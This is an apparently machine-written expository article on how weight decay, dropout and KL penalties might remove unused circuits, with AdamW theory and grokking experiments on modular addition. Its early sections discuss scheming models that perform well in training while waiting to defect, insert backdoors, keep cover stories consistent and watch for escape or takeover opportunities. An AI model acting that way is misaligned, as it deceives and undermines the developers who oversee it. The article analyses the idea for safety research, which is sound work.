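# Weight decay and other explicit regularizers as pressure against unused computation in neural networks

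## Regularizers, unused computation and the argument about scheming

A regularizer is a term or procedure that developers add to a neural network's training and that acts on the network independently of its task. The most common one is weight decay, which shrinks every adjustable number in the network by a small fraction at each training step. Some AI safety researchers are interested in whether weight decay also removes computation that doesn't help with the task. If the only parts of the network that grow back are those that help, the rest should fade. Strategic deception might fade too, because working out why to behave well in training, and for how long, is extra computation that a model without hidden reasons for behaving well can skip.

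### Training, weights and circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how bad the network's outputs are on the training examples. In pretraining, a language model's first and longest phase of training, the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next in a text.

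The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. At each gradient step, the simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, multiplies it by the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. Adam, a widely used alternative, also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and uses them to scale that weight's steps.

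The task affects a weight only through the gradient. If a weight has no influence on the loss for any training example, its gradient is zero and plain SGD leaves it unchanged. Useless computation could then remain in a network indefinitely, so explicit regularizers are the natural candidates for removing it.

Researchers who study what networks compute internally use the word "circuit" for a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. The idea grew into a research programme in 2020, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). *Zoom In*, an article from that programme, describes a circuit as a subgraph of the network, made up of features (things the network detects) and the weights that connect them. One well-understood circuit forms in small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number (addition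 on a clock face with a prime number of hours). *Grokking Can Be Steered*, by Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), explains that this circuit represents each number as an angle on a circle, at a few frequencies, and adds the angles.

### The AdamW update

Most of the evidence about large language models concerns weight decay in one optimizer, AdamW. At each step it changes every weight θ as follows:

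θ ← θ − γ·m̂/(√v̂ + ε) − γλθ

Here γ is the learning rate, m̂ is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, and v̂ is a running average of their squares. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The last term is the weight decay, and λ is the decay coefficient. In addition to the gradient update, each step shrinks the weight by a fraction γλ of its size. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) gives λ = 0.1 as a kind of default for language model pretraining.

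If a weight has no gradient, only the decay term acts on it, and it shrinks exponentially. With illustrative values of λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, it loses three parts in 100,000 per step and halves in about 23,000 steps.

When a weight's gradients all point the same way, m̂/√v̂ is close to 1 however small they are, so the task gradient moves the weight by about γ per step. Decay moves a weight of size 0.05 by only 0.005γ. Even if the gradients are mostly noise, an average gradient of half a percent of their typical size is enough to balance this decay. The formula alone therefore gives a reason to distinguish weights that contribute nothing from weights that contribute little.

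AdamW uses decoupled decay, which shrinks the weights directly, separately from the gradient step. The older method, coupled decay or the L2 penalty, adds a term proportional to the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The gradient of that term, λθ, enters the optimizer together with the task gradient. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, proved that the two methods are equivalent for standard SGD if λ is rescaled by the learning rate, but not for optimizers like Adam. With coupled decay, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with the task gradient, so weights with large gradients decay less.

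Suppose three weights each have size 1, and λ = 0.1. The first weight's task gradients fluctuate around zero with a typical size of 10, the second's do so with a typical size of 1, and the third has no task gradient. Decoupled decay shrinks each weight by 0.1γ per step. Coupled decay shrinks the first by about 0.01γ, the second by about 0.1γ and the third by about γ. The third shrinks the most because its whole gradient is the penalty, which Adam divides by the penalty's own size.

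Coupled decay in Adam therefore shrinks idle weights much faster than decoupled decay does. Sager and colleagues trained their reference networks with Adam and coupled decay at a coefficient of 0.001. By the same arithmetic, an idle weight of size 1 would shrink about a thousand times faster in those networks than under decoupled decay with the same coefficient. A small network that loses its unused neurons under coupled decay is weak evidence that a language model trained with AdamW does so at a similar pace.

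(The symbol λ needs some care too. In Loshchilov and Hutter's original formula the base learning rate does not multiply the decay term, so a value of 0.1 would take a tenth off every weight at each step. The now common form above takes off γ times that.)

Developers of language models mostly do not choose λ to remove unused computation. Han and colleagues write that weight decay served mainly to improve performance on unseen data when networks passed over the same data many times, but that in large-scale pretraining, which often makes a single pass over a huge dataset, it matters mostly for the stability and convergence of training.

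Dropout and KL penalties work differently from weight decay. Dropout sets a random selection of neuron outputs to zero at each training step, so the network cannot depend on any one of them. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, common in the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Because a KL penalty depends only on outputs, it does not penalize computation that leaves them unchanged, however large the weights involved.

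### Four kinds of unused computation

Unused computation is computation that a network can carry out but that does little or nothing to lower the training loss. The term covers several situations, and a regularizer that removes unused computation in one may preserve it in another.

Some computation is never active on the training data. *Training Trace Priors*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that cooperates in training but defects on some rare or unfamiliar input. The computation behind the defection never runs in training, because it would raise the loss and the developers would notice. If its neurons output exactly zero when inactive, its weights get no gradient and weight decay shrinks them unopposed. Dropout has no effect on these neurons because their output is already zero.

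Other computation runs without affecting the output. A follow-up post, *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, describes the decision to defect, in its simplest form, as a gate that always outputs False in training and True in deployment. The computation behind the gate is inactive in training, but the gate itself, and whatever feeds it, may run on every training example. A neuron's activity is therefore a poor measure of whether the network uses it. Sager and colleagues instead measure use by a neuron's outgoing weights, because at a given level of activity, a neuron with small outgoing weights has little effect on the output. They call a neuron nearly unused when the overall size of its outgoing weights is below a tenth of its layer's average. Such a neuron may still compute something intricate, which would affect the output again if those weights grew back.

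Two circuits are redundant if they do the same job, so that deleting either one barely raises the loss but deleting both ruins performance. A penalty on squared weights can favour keeping both. In the simplest case, two weights multiply the same signal and the network adds the results. A single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1² = 1, while two weights of ½ produce the same output with a total penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½. If one circuit needs larger weights than the other for the same output, the penalty instead favours removing it. This is the usual explanation of grokking, in which a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. Dropout encourages redundancy directly, because any single copy may be missing at a given training step.

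The last kind is useful, but only on rare inputs. *Training Trace Priors* gives the example of an image classifier with separate sub-circuits for cats and dogs, trained on data in which cats are far more common. The dog circuit gets a gradient only when a dog appears, and decay shrinks it at every step in between. With the illustrative numbers above, a gap of 1,000 steps shrinks its weights by about 3 percent, which the next few dogs can presumably restore. Stronger decay or longer gaps would start to erase the network's ability to recognize dogs. Until a rare input arrives, training affects its circuit in the same way as a circuit for an input that never comes, so any regularizer strong enough to remove the unused circuit quickly also puts the useful one at risk.

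### Scheming and its costs

A model is scheming if it performs well in training as a means to a goal that its developers did not intend. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a somewhat narrower definition, in which the model performs well specifically to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. He put the probability of this at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level that understands its own training, if developers use standard methods. An older name for scheming is deceptive alignment, which *How likely is deceptive alignment?* explains as a model looking aligned on the training data because it is actively trying to, for instrumental reasons.

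The term "scheming" has since been used more broadly. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents with deployed systems, counts any covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The annotator guidelines in *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, require both a long-term goal of self-protection or power and deliberate concealment. An agent could meet either definition because of something in its deployment instructions, without having any strategy about training. The argument about regularizers depends on the older sense, because it concerns reasoning that occurs while training is still changing the weights.

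The argument starts from the work that a schemer has to do and that a model simply aiming at the task does not. On Carlsmith's account, a schemer must reason from its long-term goal to the conclusion that it should do well in training, which includes predicting what doing well involves. It must also check, often and accurately enough, whether the time has come to escape or take over, while its developers may be setting traps that look like opportunities. Carlsmith treats undermining the developers in the meantime as optional, but a schemer that does so, for example by inserting backdoors into code, has the added work of carrying out the sabotage and keeping its cover stories consistent.

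This extra reasoning can put a schemer at a disadvantage in two ways. It may lower performance directly, because computation used for strategy is not available for the task. Carlsmith roughly estimates that the initial decision alone uses 0.1 percent of the available computation. Training may also disfavour the extra reasoning even where performance is the same, and an explicit regularizer is a deliberate pressure of this kind.

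The extra reasoning that scheming requires mostly slows the network by adding steps of computation, while weight decay penalizes large weights. A long chain of reasoning that runs on small weights, or on weights the network needs anyway, is slow but adds little to the weight decay penalty. Carlsmith allows that the extra reasoning may also need its own machinery in the weights, and weight decay is relevant to the argument to the extent that this is true.

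### Three questions for the evidence

One reader of *Training Trace Priors* proposed weight decay as a partial remedy for hidden behaviours, on the principle of "use it or lose it": if a set of weights does not affect the loss, no gradient will stop decay from pushing it to zero. The AdamW formula confirms this for weights with no gradient. The formula alone does not show what happens to computation that is redundant, slightly useful or spread across many layers, which requires theory and controlled experiments on small networks.

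This pressure may be too weak to matter in practice. Carlsmith uses "slack" to mean the room training leaves for small inefficiencies to survive. He doubts that training is sensitive to differences of a fraction of a percent, which could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as how early developers stop training. Whether weight decay is strong enough depends on the decay coefficient, the learning rate and the number of steps, all of which developers choose for other reasons. Measurements from language models are better evidence on this question than results from small networks trained with coupled decay.

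Weight decay may not be able to suppress strategic reasoning while sparing useful reasoning, because the two may not use separate circuits. A reader of *Training Trace Priors* gave the example of a model that has trained only on sums of two single digits in ascending order, and then gets 10 + 2 and answers 12. The input is new, but the model may be using the same algorithm it used throughout training. Deception could likewise be an ordinary ability to plan and to predict what people will do, applied to an unusual situation. The weights behind such an ability get a strong gradient from ordinary tasks, so decay will not remove them. It could remove whatever is used only for scheming, perhaps the long-term goal itself. Carlsmith raises the possibility that a model stores the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. Training might then reinforce the stored conclusion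 and remove the goals that led to it.

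## Theory: what a penalty on weight size removes and what it leaves

The simplest theory of weight decay treats it as a cost added to the task loss L. Training then minimizes

L(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖², the squared norm, is the sum of the squares of all the weights. This is the L2 penalty, which for plain gradient descent is equivalent to weight decay. AdamW does not minimize this sum, and several conclusions that hold for plain gradient descent fail for it. The plain case is the easier place to start.

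### The survival condition

Suppose a circuit has weights a that no other circuit uses, and multiply all of them by a factor c. Training can settle only at a stationary point, where the total cost has zero slope in every direction, including the direction in which c changes. At c = 1 this requires

−dL/dc = λ‖a‖²

The left side is how much the loss falls per proportional increase in the circuit's weights, and the right side is λ times the circuit's squared norm. For example, 10,000 weights of size 0.02 have a squared norm of 4. With λ = 0.001, these weights keep their size only if making them 1 percent larger would lower the loss by 0.00004. If the gain is smaller, the circuit shrinks. If the circuit never affects the loss, the left side is zero at every size, and the weights shrink exponentially towards zero.

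Whether weight decay shrinks a circuit depends on how much the loss would fall if the circuit grew slightly, not on how much it would rise if the circuit were deleted. Deleting a circuit might raise the loss a lot even though enlarging it would barely lower the loss, because the network's answers are already right. Weight decay shrinks such a circuit until further shrinking would noticeably raise the loss, and the circuit then stays at that size. A small norm is therefore poor evidence that a circuit is unimportant.

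Weight decay can shrink a slightly useful circuit a little or remove it, depending on how the circuit's output grows with its weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, consider networks of ReLU neurons, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise. In such a network with κ layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c ≥ 0 multiplies the output by c^κ. Suppose a small circuit in this setting lowers the loss by b·c^κ, and the squared norm of its weights is N at c = 1. Its penalty is then (λ/2)Nc².

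With κ = 1, the benefit exceeds the penalty whenever c is small enough, so some of the circuit always survives. With κ = 2, both grow as c², and the circuit survives if b exceeds λN/2 and vanishes otherwise. With κ = 3 or more, the penalty exceeds the benefit at small c, no matter how large b is. A deep circuit that has become small enough therefore keeps shrinking, even if a full-size version would lower the loss by far more than its penalty. It also can't grow from almost nothing through small steps that each reduce the sum of loss and penalty.

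Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, worked out the case κ = 2 exactly for two-layer ReLU networks with a squared-error loss and very small training steps. They define a neuron's amplitude as the size of its incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weight. If a neuron is inactive on every training input, its amplitude decays as e^(−2λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. If it is active and its incoming and outgoing weights are equal in size, its amplitude stays constant when the correlation between its output and the network's remaining error has size λ/2 and the sign that makes the neuron useful. If the correlation is weaker, the amplitude shrinks exponentially. In this setting, weight decay therefore removes neurons that help too little as well as those that don't help at all.

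The factor of 2 in the exponent comes from the circuit having two layers. Both layers shrink at once, so when the weights have halved, the circuit's output has fallen to a quarter of its original size. A five-layer circuit's output would have fallen to about 3 percent. Deeper unused circuits therefore lose their influence faster, even though depth doesn't change how fast each weight shrinks.

The survival condition also constrains whole layers. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of any one layer doubles the output, so the left side of the condition is the same for every layer, and all layers must have the same norm. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (2025) proves this equality for stationary points of the penalized loss. It also proves that the weight matrices at these points tend to have low rank, so each layer transmits only a few independent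 directions of its input. In its experiments, this tendency grew stronger as λ increased, even in networks with few layers and many classification mistakes.

### When one circuit is cheaper than two

The introduction gave an example in which two weights of ½ had a lower penalty than a single weight of 1. The general result depends on κ again. Let n identical copies of a circuit share one output between them, so that each supplies 1/n of it. Each copy must then have its weights scaled by c = n^(−1/κ). Adding up the n squared norms gives a total of

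n · c² = n^(1−2/κ)

times the squared norm of a single full-size copy. For two copies, the total is 0.5 at κ = 1, exactly 1 at κ = 2, and 1.26 at κ = 3. The penalty favours duplicates in one-layer circuits, is neutral about them in two-layer circuits, and opposes them in deeper ones.

Work on sparsity (networks in which most weights or neurons are zero) leads to the same exponent. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) replaces each weight w by a product of D factors and penalizes the squares of the factors. For a given w, the penalty is smallest when all the factors have the same size, and it is then proportional to |w|^(2/D). With D = 2 this is |w|, a standard penalty for driving unneeded weights to exactly zero. More factors strengthen the preference for zeros. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) makes a similar point about ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, where weight decay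 acts like a penalty on the product of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weight norms and so favours solutions with few active neurons.

A penalty on weight size can favour few distinct neurons even if it is neutral about exact duplicates. In the two-layer networks that Xu and colleagues studied, weight decay pulled the incoming weights of similar neurons towards a common direction, so that each group acted as a single neuron. In one run with 200 neurons, the network had fitted its data by about epoch 450 and the neurons' amplitudes had settled by about epoch 16,000, but the surviving neurons kept drawing together into tight groups after that. This reduced the number of different computations but left many copies of each remaining one.

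Circuits that do the same job usually differ in efficiency, meaning how large an output they produce for a given norm. Varma and colleagues proved a theorem for the case where several circuits give identical outputs on the training data, the network adds these outputs in adjustable proportions, and the penalty is the sum of the circuits' squared norms. In the theorem, P is the norm a circuit needs to produce a standard output, and a circuit's output grows as its norm to the power κ. If κ is 2 or more, the minimum of the penalized loss gives zero weight to every circuit except the most efficient. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps a share, proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

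At κ = 1, a circuit that needs twice the norm of its competitor produces a fifth of the total output. Varma and colleagues simulated grokking with the same ratio of norms and κ = 1.2, for which the memorizing circuit's share is a ninth by the theorem. Stronger decay changes the total output and the speed of the process, but not each circuit's share at the minimum, because the decay coefficient doesn't appear in the formula for the shares.

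Training may also fail to reach that minimum. Suppose κ = 3, and an inefficient circuit supplies the whole output while an efficient one, which needs half the norm, supplies almost none. Under the survival condition, the efficient circuit grows only once its weights, relative to their full-size values, are more than a quarter as large as those of the inefficient one. At that point it supplies about 1.5 percent of the output. Below this share, the penalty pushes it back towards zero, so some other pressure, such as the task gradient early in training, has to build it up first.

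Varma and colleagues present their model as a check that their explanation of grokking is sufficient, not as a quantitative prediction. Its circuits are fixed lookup tables that training can only scale up or down, and each has its own norm. If two circuits share weights, however, the penalty counts those weights once, and removing one circuit lowers the penalty only through the weights that the other doesn't need.

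### What AdamW does instead

AdamW divides the task gradient by its recent typical size but applies the decay undivided. The balance between them is therefore different. Suppose that a weight's gradient has a small average ḡ and fluctuates around it with a much larger typical size σ. The weight comes to rest, on average, when ḡ/σ = −λθ. Multiplying by σθ and adding up over a circuit's weights gives a new survival condition:

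−dL/dc = λ · Σ σθ²

Each squared weight is now penalized in proportion to the size of its own gradients. If a circuit's effect on the loss were a thousand times smaller, its average gradient and its gradient noise would both fall by that factor, and so would both sides of the equation. Whether AdamW keeps a circuit therefore depends on how large its average gradient is relative to its gradient noise, and a small contribution to the loss is not enough for AdamW to remove it.

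This holds until the gradients are so small that the constant ε in AdamW's denominator is no longer negligible. Below that point, the task updates weaken and decay dominates. Sager and colleagues identified ε as one of three ways neurons fall out of use, alongside coupled decay and the decay of adjustable per-neuron scaling factors. In all three, a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large relative to the rest of its update.

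Without gradient noise, if a weight's gradient always has the same sign, AdamW's gradient step moves the weight by about γ while decay pulls it back by γλ|θ|. These cancel at |θ| = 1/λ, so either the task gradient falls to zero at some smaller |θ|, or |θ| ends at 1/λ. *Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves a general version. If AdamW computes its gradients on the whole dataset and converges, it converges to a point that meets the first-order conditions for minimizing the task loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. The theorem also requires that the learning rate never rises, that its sum over all steps is infinite, and that the running average of gradients has a memory no longer than that of the running average of squared gradients.

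At λ = 0.1 the limit is 10, far above the size of typical weights in a language model, so weights rarely reach it. For weights below the limit, the theorem requires only that the task gradient be zero. Two solutions with the same loss can both satisfy this, even if one has much larger weights than the other or contains a redundant circuit. The theorem therefore lacks the preference for small norms that produced the survival condition and the duplication formula.

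Xie and Li tested the limit on a small two-layer language model, using strong decay coefficients of 1 and 2. The largest weight approached 1 and ½ under settings that suited the theory, but could exceed those values under Adam's default averaging settings. The limit still held approximately when each batch was half the dataset. They think weights are unlikely to reach the limit when gradient noise is large, because the noise raises AdamW's denominator without raising the average gradient. Language model training uses a tiny part of its data at each step, so the noisy case is more relevant.

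### The noise floor

A weight that does nothing useful can still receive gradient noise. On some batches a slightly larger value would have lowered the loss, and on others it would have raised it, with an average of zero. Ignoring the averaging of gradients over time, AdamW turns this noise into random steps u with mean zero and typical size 1:

θ ← (1 − γλ)θ − γu

The average of θ² therefore shrinks by the factor (1 − γλ)² and grows by γ² at every step. It stops changing when γ² = (2γλ − γ²λ²)·θ². Since γλ is tiny, this gives a typical size of

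|θ| ≈ √(γ/(2λ))

With the illustrative values from the introduction, a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the noise floor is about 0.04. Weight decay leaves the weight at this level rather than at zero.

Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, derived the same value with gradient averaging included. Averaging makes each step smaller but spreads each gradient's effect over many steps, so its total effect on the weights is unchanged. They treat all C weights leading into a neuron as a vector, whose length settles at √(γC/(2λ)). Random steps are mostly perpendicular to a long vector, so by Pythagoras's theorem they lengthen it slightly, while decay shortens it. These effects balance in what they call rotational equilibrium, where the length is constant but the vector keeps turning at an average rate set by the product γλ.

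The analysis assumes that noise dominates the gradients entirely, but it also predicted the behaviour of real networks well. Kosson and colleagues found that the average rotation of layers converged to the predicted value in an image classifier and in a small GPT-2 language model with extra weight normalization. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) gives an equivalent steady state for AdamW, in which the ratio of gradient size to weight size, suitably weighted, is √(2λ/γ). With coupled decay, the equilibrium length also depends on gradient size. Kosson and colleagues found that rotation rates under coupled decay differed by a factor of about 30 between the layers of one network, while under AdamW the layers behaved similarly.

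Because of the noise floor, AdamW cannot reliably separate slightly useful weights from useless ones. If a weight's average gradient is a fraction s of its typical gradient size, the weight settles at about s/λ. That value exceeds the noise floor only if s is larger than √(γλ/2), or about 0.4 percent with the same illustrative values. If s is smaller, the weight's value is mostly noise, even if the weight contributes a little to the task.

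A weight whose gradient is exactly zero has no gradient noise to hold it above a minimum size, so weight decay keeps shrinking it. In a circuit made of such weights, all of them shrink by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. For example, the inactive ReLU neurons in the analysis by Xu and colleagues keep the direction of their incoming weights as those weights shrink. The circuit still computes the same thing but with a smaller output, and amplifying it would restore the computation.

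Noisy useless weights lose their original values at the same rate, because the expected value of the random walk after t steps is (1 − γλ)^t times the starting value. But new noise replaces what decay removes, so the circuit's norm can stay at a normal level while its computation disappears. Weight size is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a computation survives, since very small weights may still contain an intact one and weights of ordinary size may contain only noise.

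Learning rates also change during training, typically rising during an initial warmup phase and then falling, so the noise floor rises and falls too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training as a continual adjustment to a moving target. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out that the equilibrium formula is accurate only while the weights adjust faster than the target moves, and that they adjust more slowly as the learning rate falls. Kosson and colleagues observed weights dropping out of equilibrium late in training for this reason. In one of their translation experiments, the decay was too weak for the network to reach equilibrium.

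### Normalization layers

Language models contain normalization layers, which rescale a vector of activations to a standard size. If a normalization layer directly follows a weight matrix W, multiplying W by any positive c does not change the network's output. The loss is then scale-invariant in W, meaning L(cW) = L(W).

The left side of the original survival condition is then zero for every W, however important the matrix is. Shrinking the matrix always lowers the penalty and never raises the task loss, so the penalized loss has no stationary point with nonzero W. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* that a size penalty cannot be the main reason weight decay improves training in this setting.

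Shrinking a weight matrix W makes its direction change faster. An AdamW step has roughly the same length whatever the size of W, so it rotates a small matrix through a larger angle than a large one. Weight decay therefore controls an effective learning rate, the angle W rotates per step. Without gradient averaging, this angle is about √(2γλ) at equilibrium, where γ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient, so halving γ and doubling λ leaves it the same.

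Wen and colleagues tested this by training two language models with the same γλ, one with a learning rate of 0.002 and λ = 0.2, the other with a learning rate of 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training losses were nearly identical, but the matrices they measured were about twice as large in the second model, as the formula √(γ/(2λ)) predicts. In these runs, the optimizer settings determined the overall size of the matrices.

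Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, varied the learning rate γ and the decay coefficient λ in small LLaMA-style language models and measured the singular values of the weight matrices. Each singular value measures how strongly a matrix transmits one of its independent directions. The singular values rose and fell together in proportion to √(γ/λ), and their relative sizes hardly changed. If stronger decay had selectively removed weak directions, the small singular values should have shrunk by a larger factor than the large ones. The low-rank results for the penalized loss concern stationary points, whereas Fan and colleagues measured AdamW in its noisy steady state, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

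Two groups also replaced weight decay with direct control of rotation. Kosson and colleagues built variants of AdamW that keep each weight vector's length constant and set its average rotation. These variants matched ordinary AdamW in most experiments without retuning, and in the rest after light tuning. Wen and colleagues fixed the norms of both the weight matrices and their updates, a method they call Hyperball. Their 1.2-billion-parameter models, trained with Hyperball and the optimizer Muon, reached losses for which AdamW would have needed 20 to 30 percent more training text. For Muon with weight decay at the same size, the figure was only about 10 percent. Weight decay therefore seems to help such models mostly by controlling the speed of learning rather than by removing unused computation.

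An unused circuit may still fade. Kosson and colleagues note that layer normalization, the usual type in language models, makes a layer scale-invariant only as a whole, not neuron by neuron. Decay shrinks all the weights in the layer and gradient steps rebuild the ones in use, so a circuit without gradients becomes smaller relative to the rest. Even Hyperball has this effect. A step of relative length η perpendicular to the existing weights increases the matrix's norm by a factor of √(1 + η²), and restoring the original norm shrinks every weight that the step did not change by a fraction of about η²/2. Removing weight decay from the optimizer therefore doesn't necessarily remove the pressure on unused circuits.

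Normalization protects some parts of a circuit from the effects of weight decay. An attention head, the component that lets a language model draw on earlier words, compares vectors called queries and keys to select which words to use. In models that normalize these vectors, the weights that produce them can shrink a great deal after a head becomes dormant without changing which words it would select. The separate weights that produce the head's output still shrink, so its influence fades.

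Developers often exempt some parameters from decay, including the adjustable gain that multiplies a normalized vector. Wen and colleagues show that multiplying the gain by some factor and dividing the next matrix by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. A useful circuit can therefore keep its full effect while its penalty falls. But scale invariance is only approximate for many language model matrices, so their size still has some direct effect on the output.

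### Applying the formulas to language models

Exponential decay is the most reliable of these results because it needs no assumption about the rest of the network, but it does require the gradient to be exactly zero. Many language models use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU, so their neurons rarely output exactly zero. A circuit that is almost inactive in such a model may still receive tiny gradients. If those gradients are well above ε, AdamW scales them up to steps of normal size, and the circuit's weights end up at the noise floor. Noise could therefore overwrite a circuit that a ReLU network would preserve in faint form.

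The duplication formula depends on κ, which is hard to assign in a language model. A circuit within one feedforward block passes through two weight matrices, so κ is about 2 and two exact copies have the same penalty as one. If the circuit passes through two such blocks, κ can approach 4, and two copies have 1.41 times the penalty of one. Normalization between the blocks complicates this, because it removes part of the effect of scaling when the circuit supplies much of the signal. The query and key weights don't follow a power law, since they change what a head attends to and not just how strong its output is. Training with AdamW also doesn't minimize the plain sum of squares.

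Xu and colleagues say there is not yet a theory of how weight decay merges neurons in transformers. The noise-floor calculation assumes constant settings and gradients with no signal, so it can't determine which of two useful circuits survives. The survival condition addresses that question, but it treats circuits as separate sets of weights and training as finished.

Once a circuit stops receiving gradient, AdamW shrinks its weights to about exp(−λ·Σγ) of their size at that point, whatever the circuit computes. Here λ is the weight decay coefficient and Σγ is the sum of the learning rates over the remaining steps. This sum is largest for circuits that stop receiving gradient early in training, while a circuit that forms near the end, when the learning rate is low, may hardly shrink at all.

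## Experiments on small networks: memorized solutions removed by weight decay

Researchers can watch weight decay remove a circuit only if they can identify and measure the network's circuits throughout training. The best-studied case is small networks that learn modular addition. These networks first memorize their training examples, then build a circuit that works for every input, and finally lose most of the memorized solution.

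### Addition on a circle

The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each from 0 to P − 1 for some prime P, and has to output their sum modulo P. With P = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7, and there are 12,769 possible pairs. A network can memorize the answer to each training pair, but this doesn't help it with other pairs.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the details of the circular method that trained networks use instead. Its frequencies are w = 2πk/P, for a few whole numbers k. For each frequency, the network takes three steps:

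1. It turns a and b into the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb.
2. It combines these into the sine and cosine of w(a + b), using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).
3. It gives every candidate answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)).

The right answer gets the highest score because it makes a + b − c equal 0 or P, so the angle is a whole number of turns. At a single frequency, the two highest-scoring wrong answers score 0.998 times as much. These wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores over several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer and the rest.

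The main network was a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and no normalization layers. It trained on 30 percent of the pairs for 40,000 epochs, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and λ = 1. Each epoch, or pass through the training data, was a single gradient step on the whole training set, so the gradients had no sampling noise and the noise floor from the previous section did not arise.

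The finished network used five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of them from the scores raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything else lowered it by 70 percent, so the remainder was slightly harmful. The network's first weight matrix also represented a sixth frequency, which the later layers hardly used but which 40,000 steps of strong weight decay had not removed.

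### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final circuit, they could measure its strength at every earlier point in training, using two altered versions of the loss. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's scores, which shows how well the general circuit would do alone. For the excluded loss, they removed only those frequencies and measured the loss on the training data, which shows how well the network could do by memorization.

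Memorization lasted until about epoch 1,400. During this phase the training loss and the excluded loss both fell, so the network was fitting the training data without using the five frequencies. The loss on unseen pairs stayed high.

During circuit formation, up to about epoch 9,400, the training and test losses barely changed. But the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, because the network increasingly used the frequency circuit to answer training examples. The sum of its squared weights fell at the same time.

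In the cleanup phase, up to about epoch 14,000, the squared weights fell sharply and the test loss dropped. The general circuit had formed well before then. On unseen pairs, the memorized solution had apparently been adding wrong scores to the right ones, and performance jumped as the wrong scores faded. During cleanup alone, exponential decay would have shrunk a weight with no gradient to 1 percent of its size.

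Four more runs with different random starting weights went through the same phases. All five finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases varied in length. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a 2026 analysis of the same task, divides training slightly differently, into memorization and two stages of generalization. In its account, weight decay also reduces the number of frequencies.

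When Nanda and colleagues trained the network without weight decay (λ = 0), it never generalized. The excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the general circuit had not formed at all. Weaker decay made grokking slower and stronger decay made it faster. Dropout on the neurons worked as a substitute for weight decay in all three runs at rates of 0.2 and 0.5. Penalizing the absolute sizes of the weights, instead of their squares, never worked as a substitute.

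### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues explain grokking by the difference in efficiency between the two circuits. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by a number above 1, which raises the probabilities of the right answers. The task gradient therefore pushes both circuits to grow while weight decay shrinks both, and the more efficient circuit grows as the other shrinks.

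On this account, grokking requires a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time in the simulation described in the previous section. The test loss never fell when the general circuit was less efficient than the memorizing one, and it fell together with the training loss when both circuits were learned equally fast.

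On this account, the size of the dataset should also matter. A memorizing circuit must store another answer for each new training pair, so it needs more norm as the dataset grows, while the general circuit handles new pairs without any change. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient, and by the theorem in the previous section, this size should not depend on λ.

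To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorize. They trained others on large datasets and checked that over 95 percent of the norm of their scores came from the trigonometric pattern. To produce scores of a given size, the memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, while the general ones needed the same norm at every dataset size. The results varied a lot between random initializations, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones.

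Varma and colleagues predicted that grokking could be reversed, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs, then continued training on a subset, with no new examples. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell from 100 percent to nearly zero. Final accuracy changed sharply at a certain subset size, and the curves of accuracy against subset size were almost identical for different values of λ. On other modular arithmetic and symmetry tasks, the transition point was also independent of λ for most datasets.

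Ungrokking shows that weight decay can push a network to lose a useful general ability. The general circuit still answered every remaining training pair correctly, but with so few pairs left, memorizing them required a smaller weight norm. The matching curves also support the prediction that λ does not determine which circuit the network ends up using.

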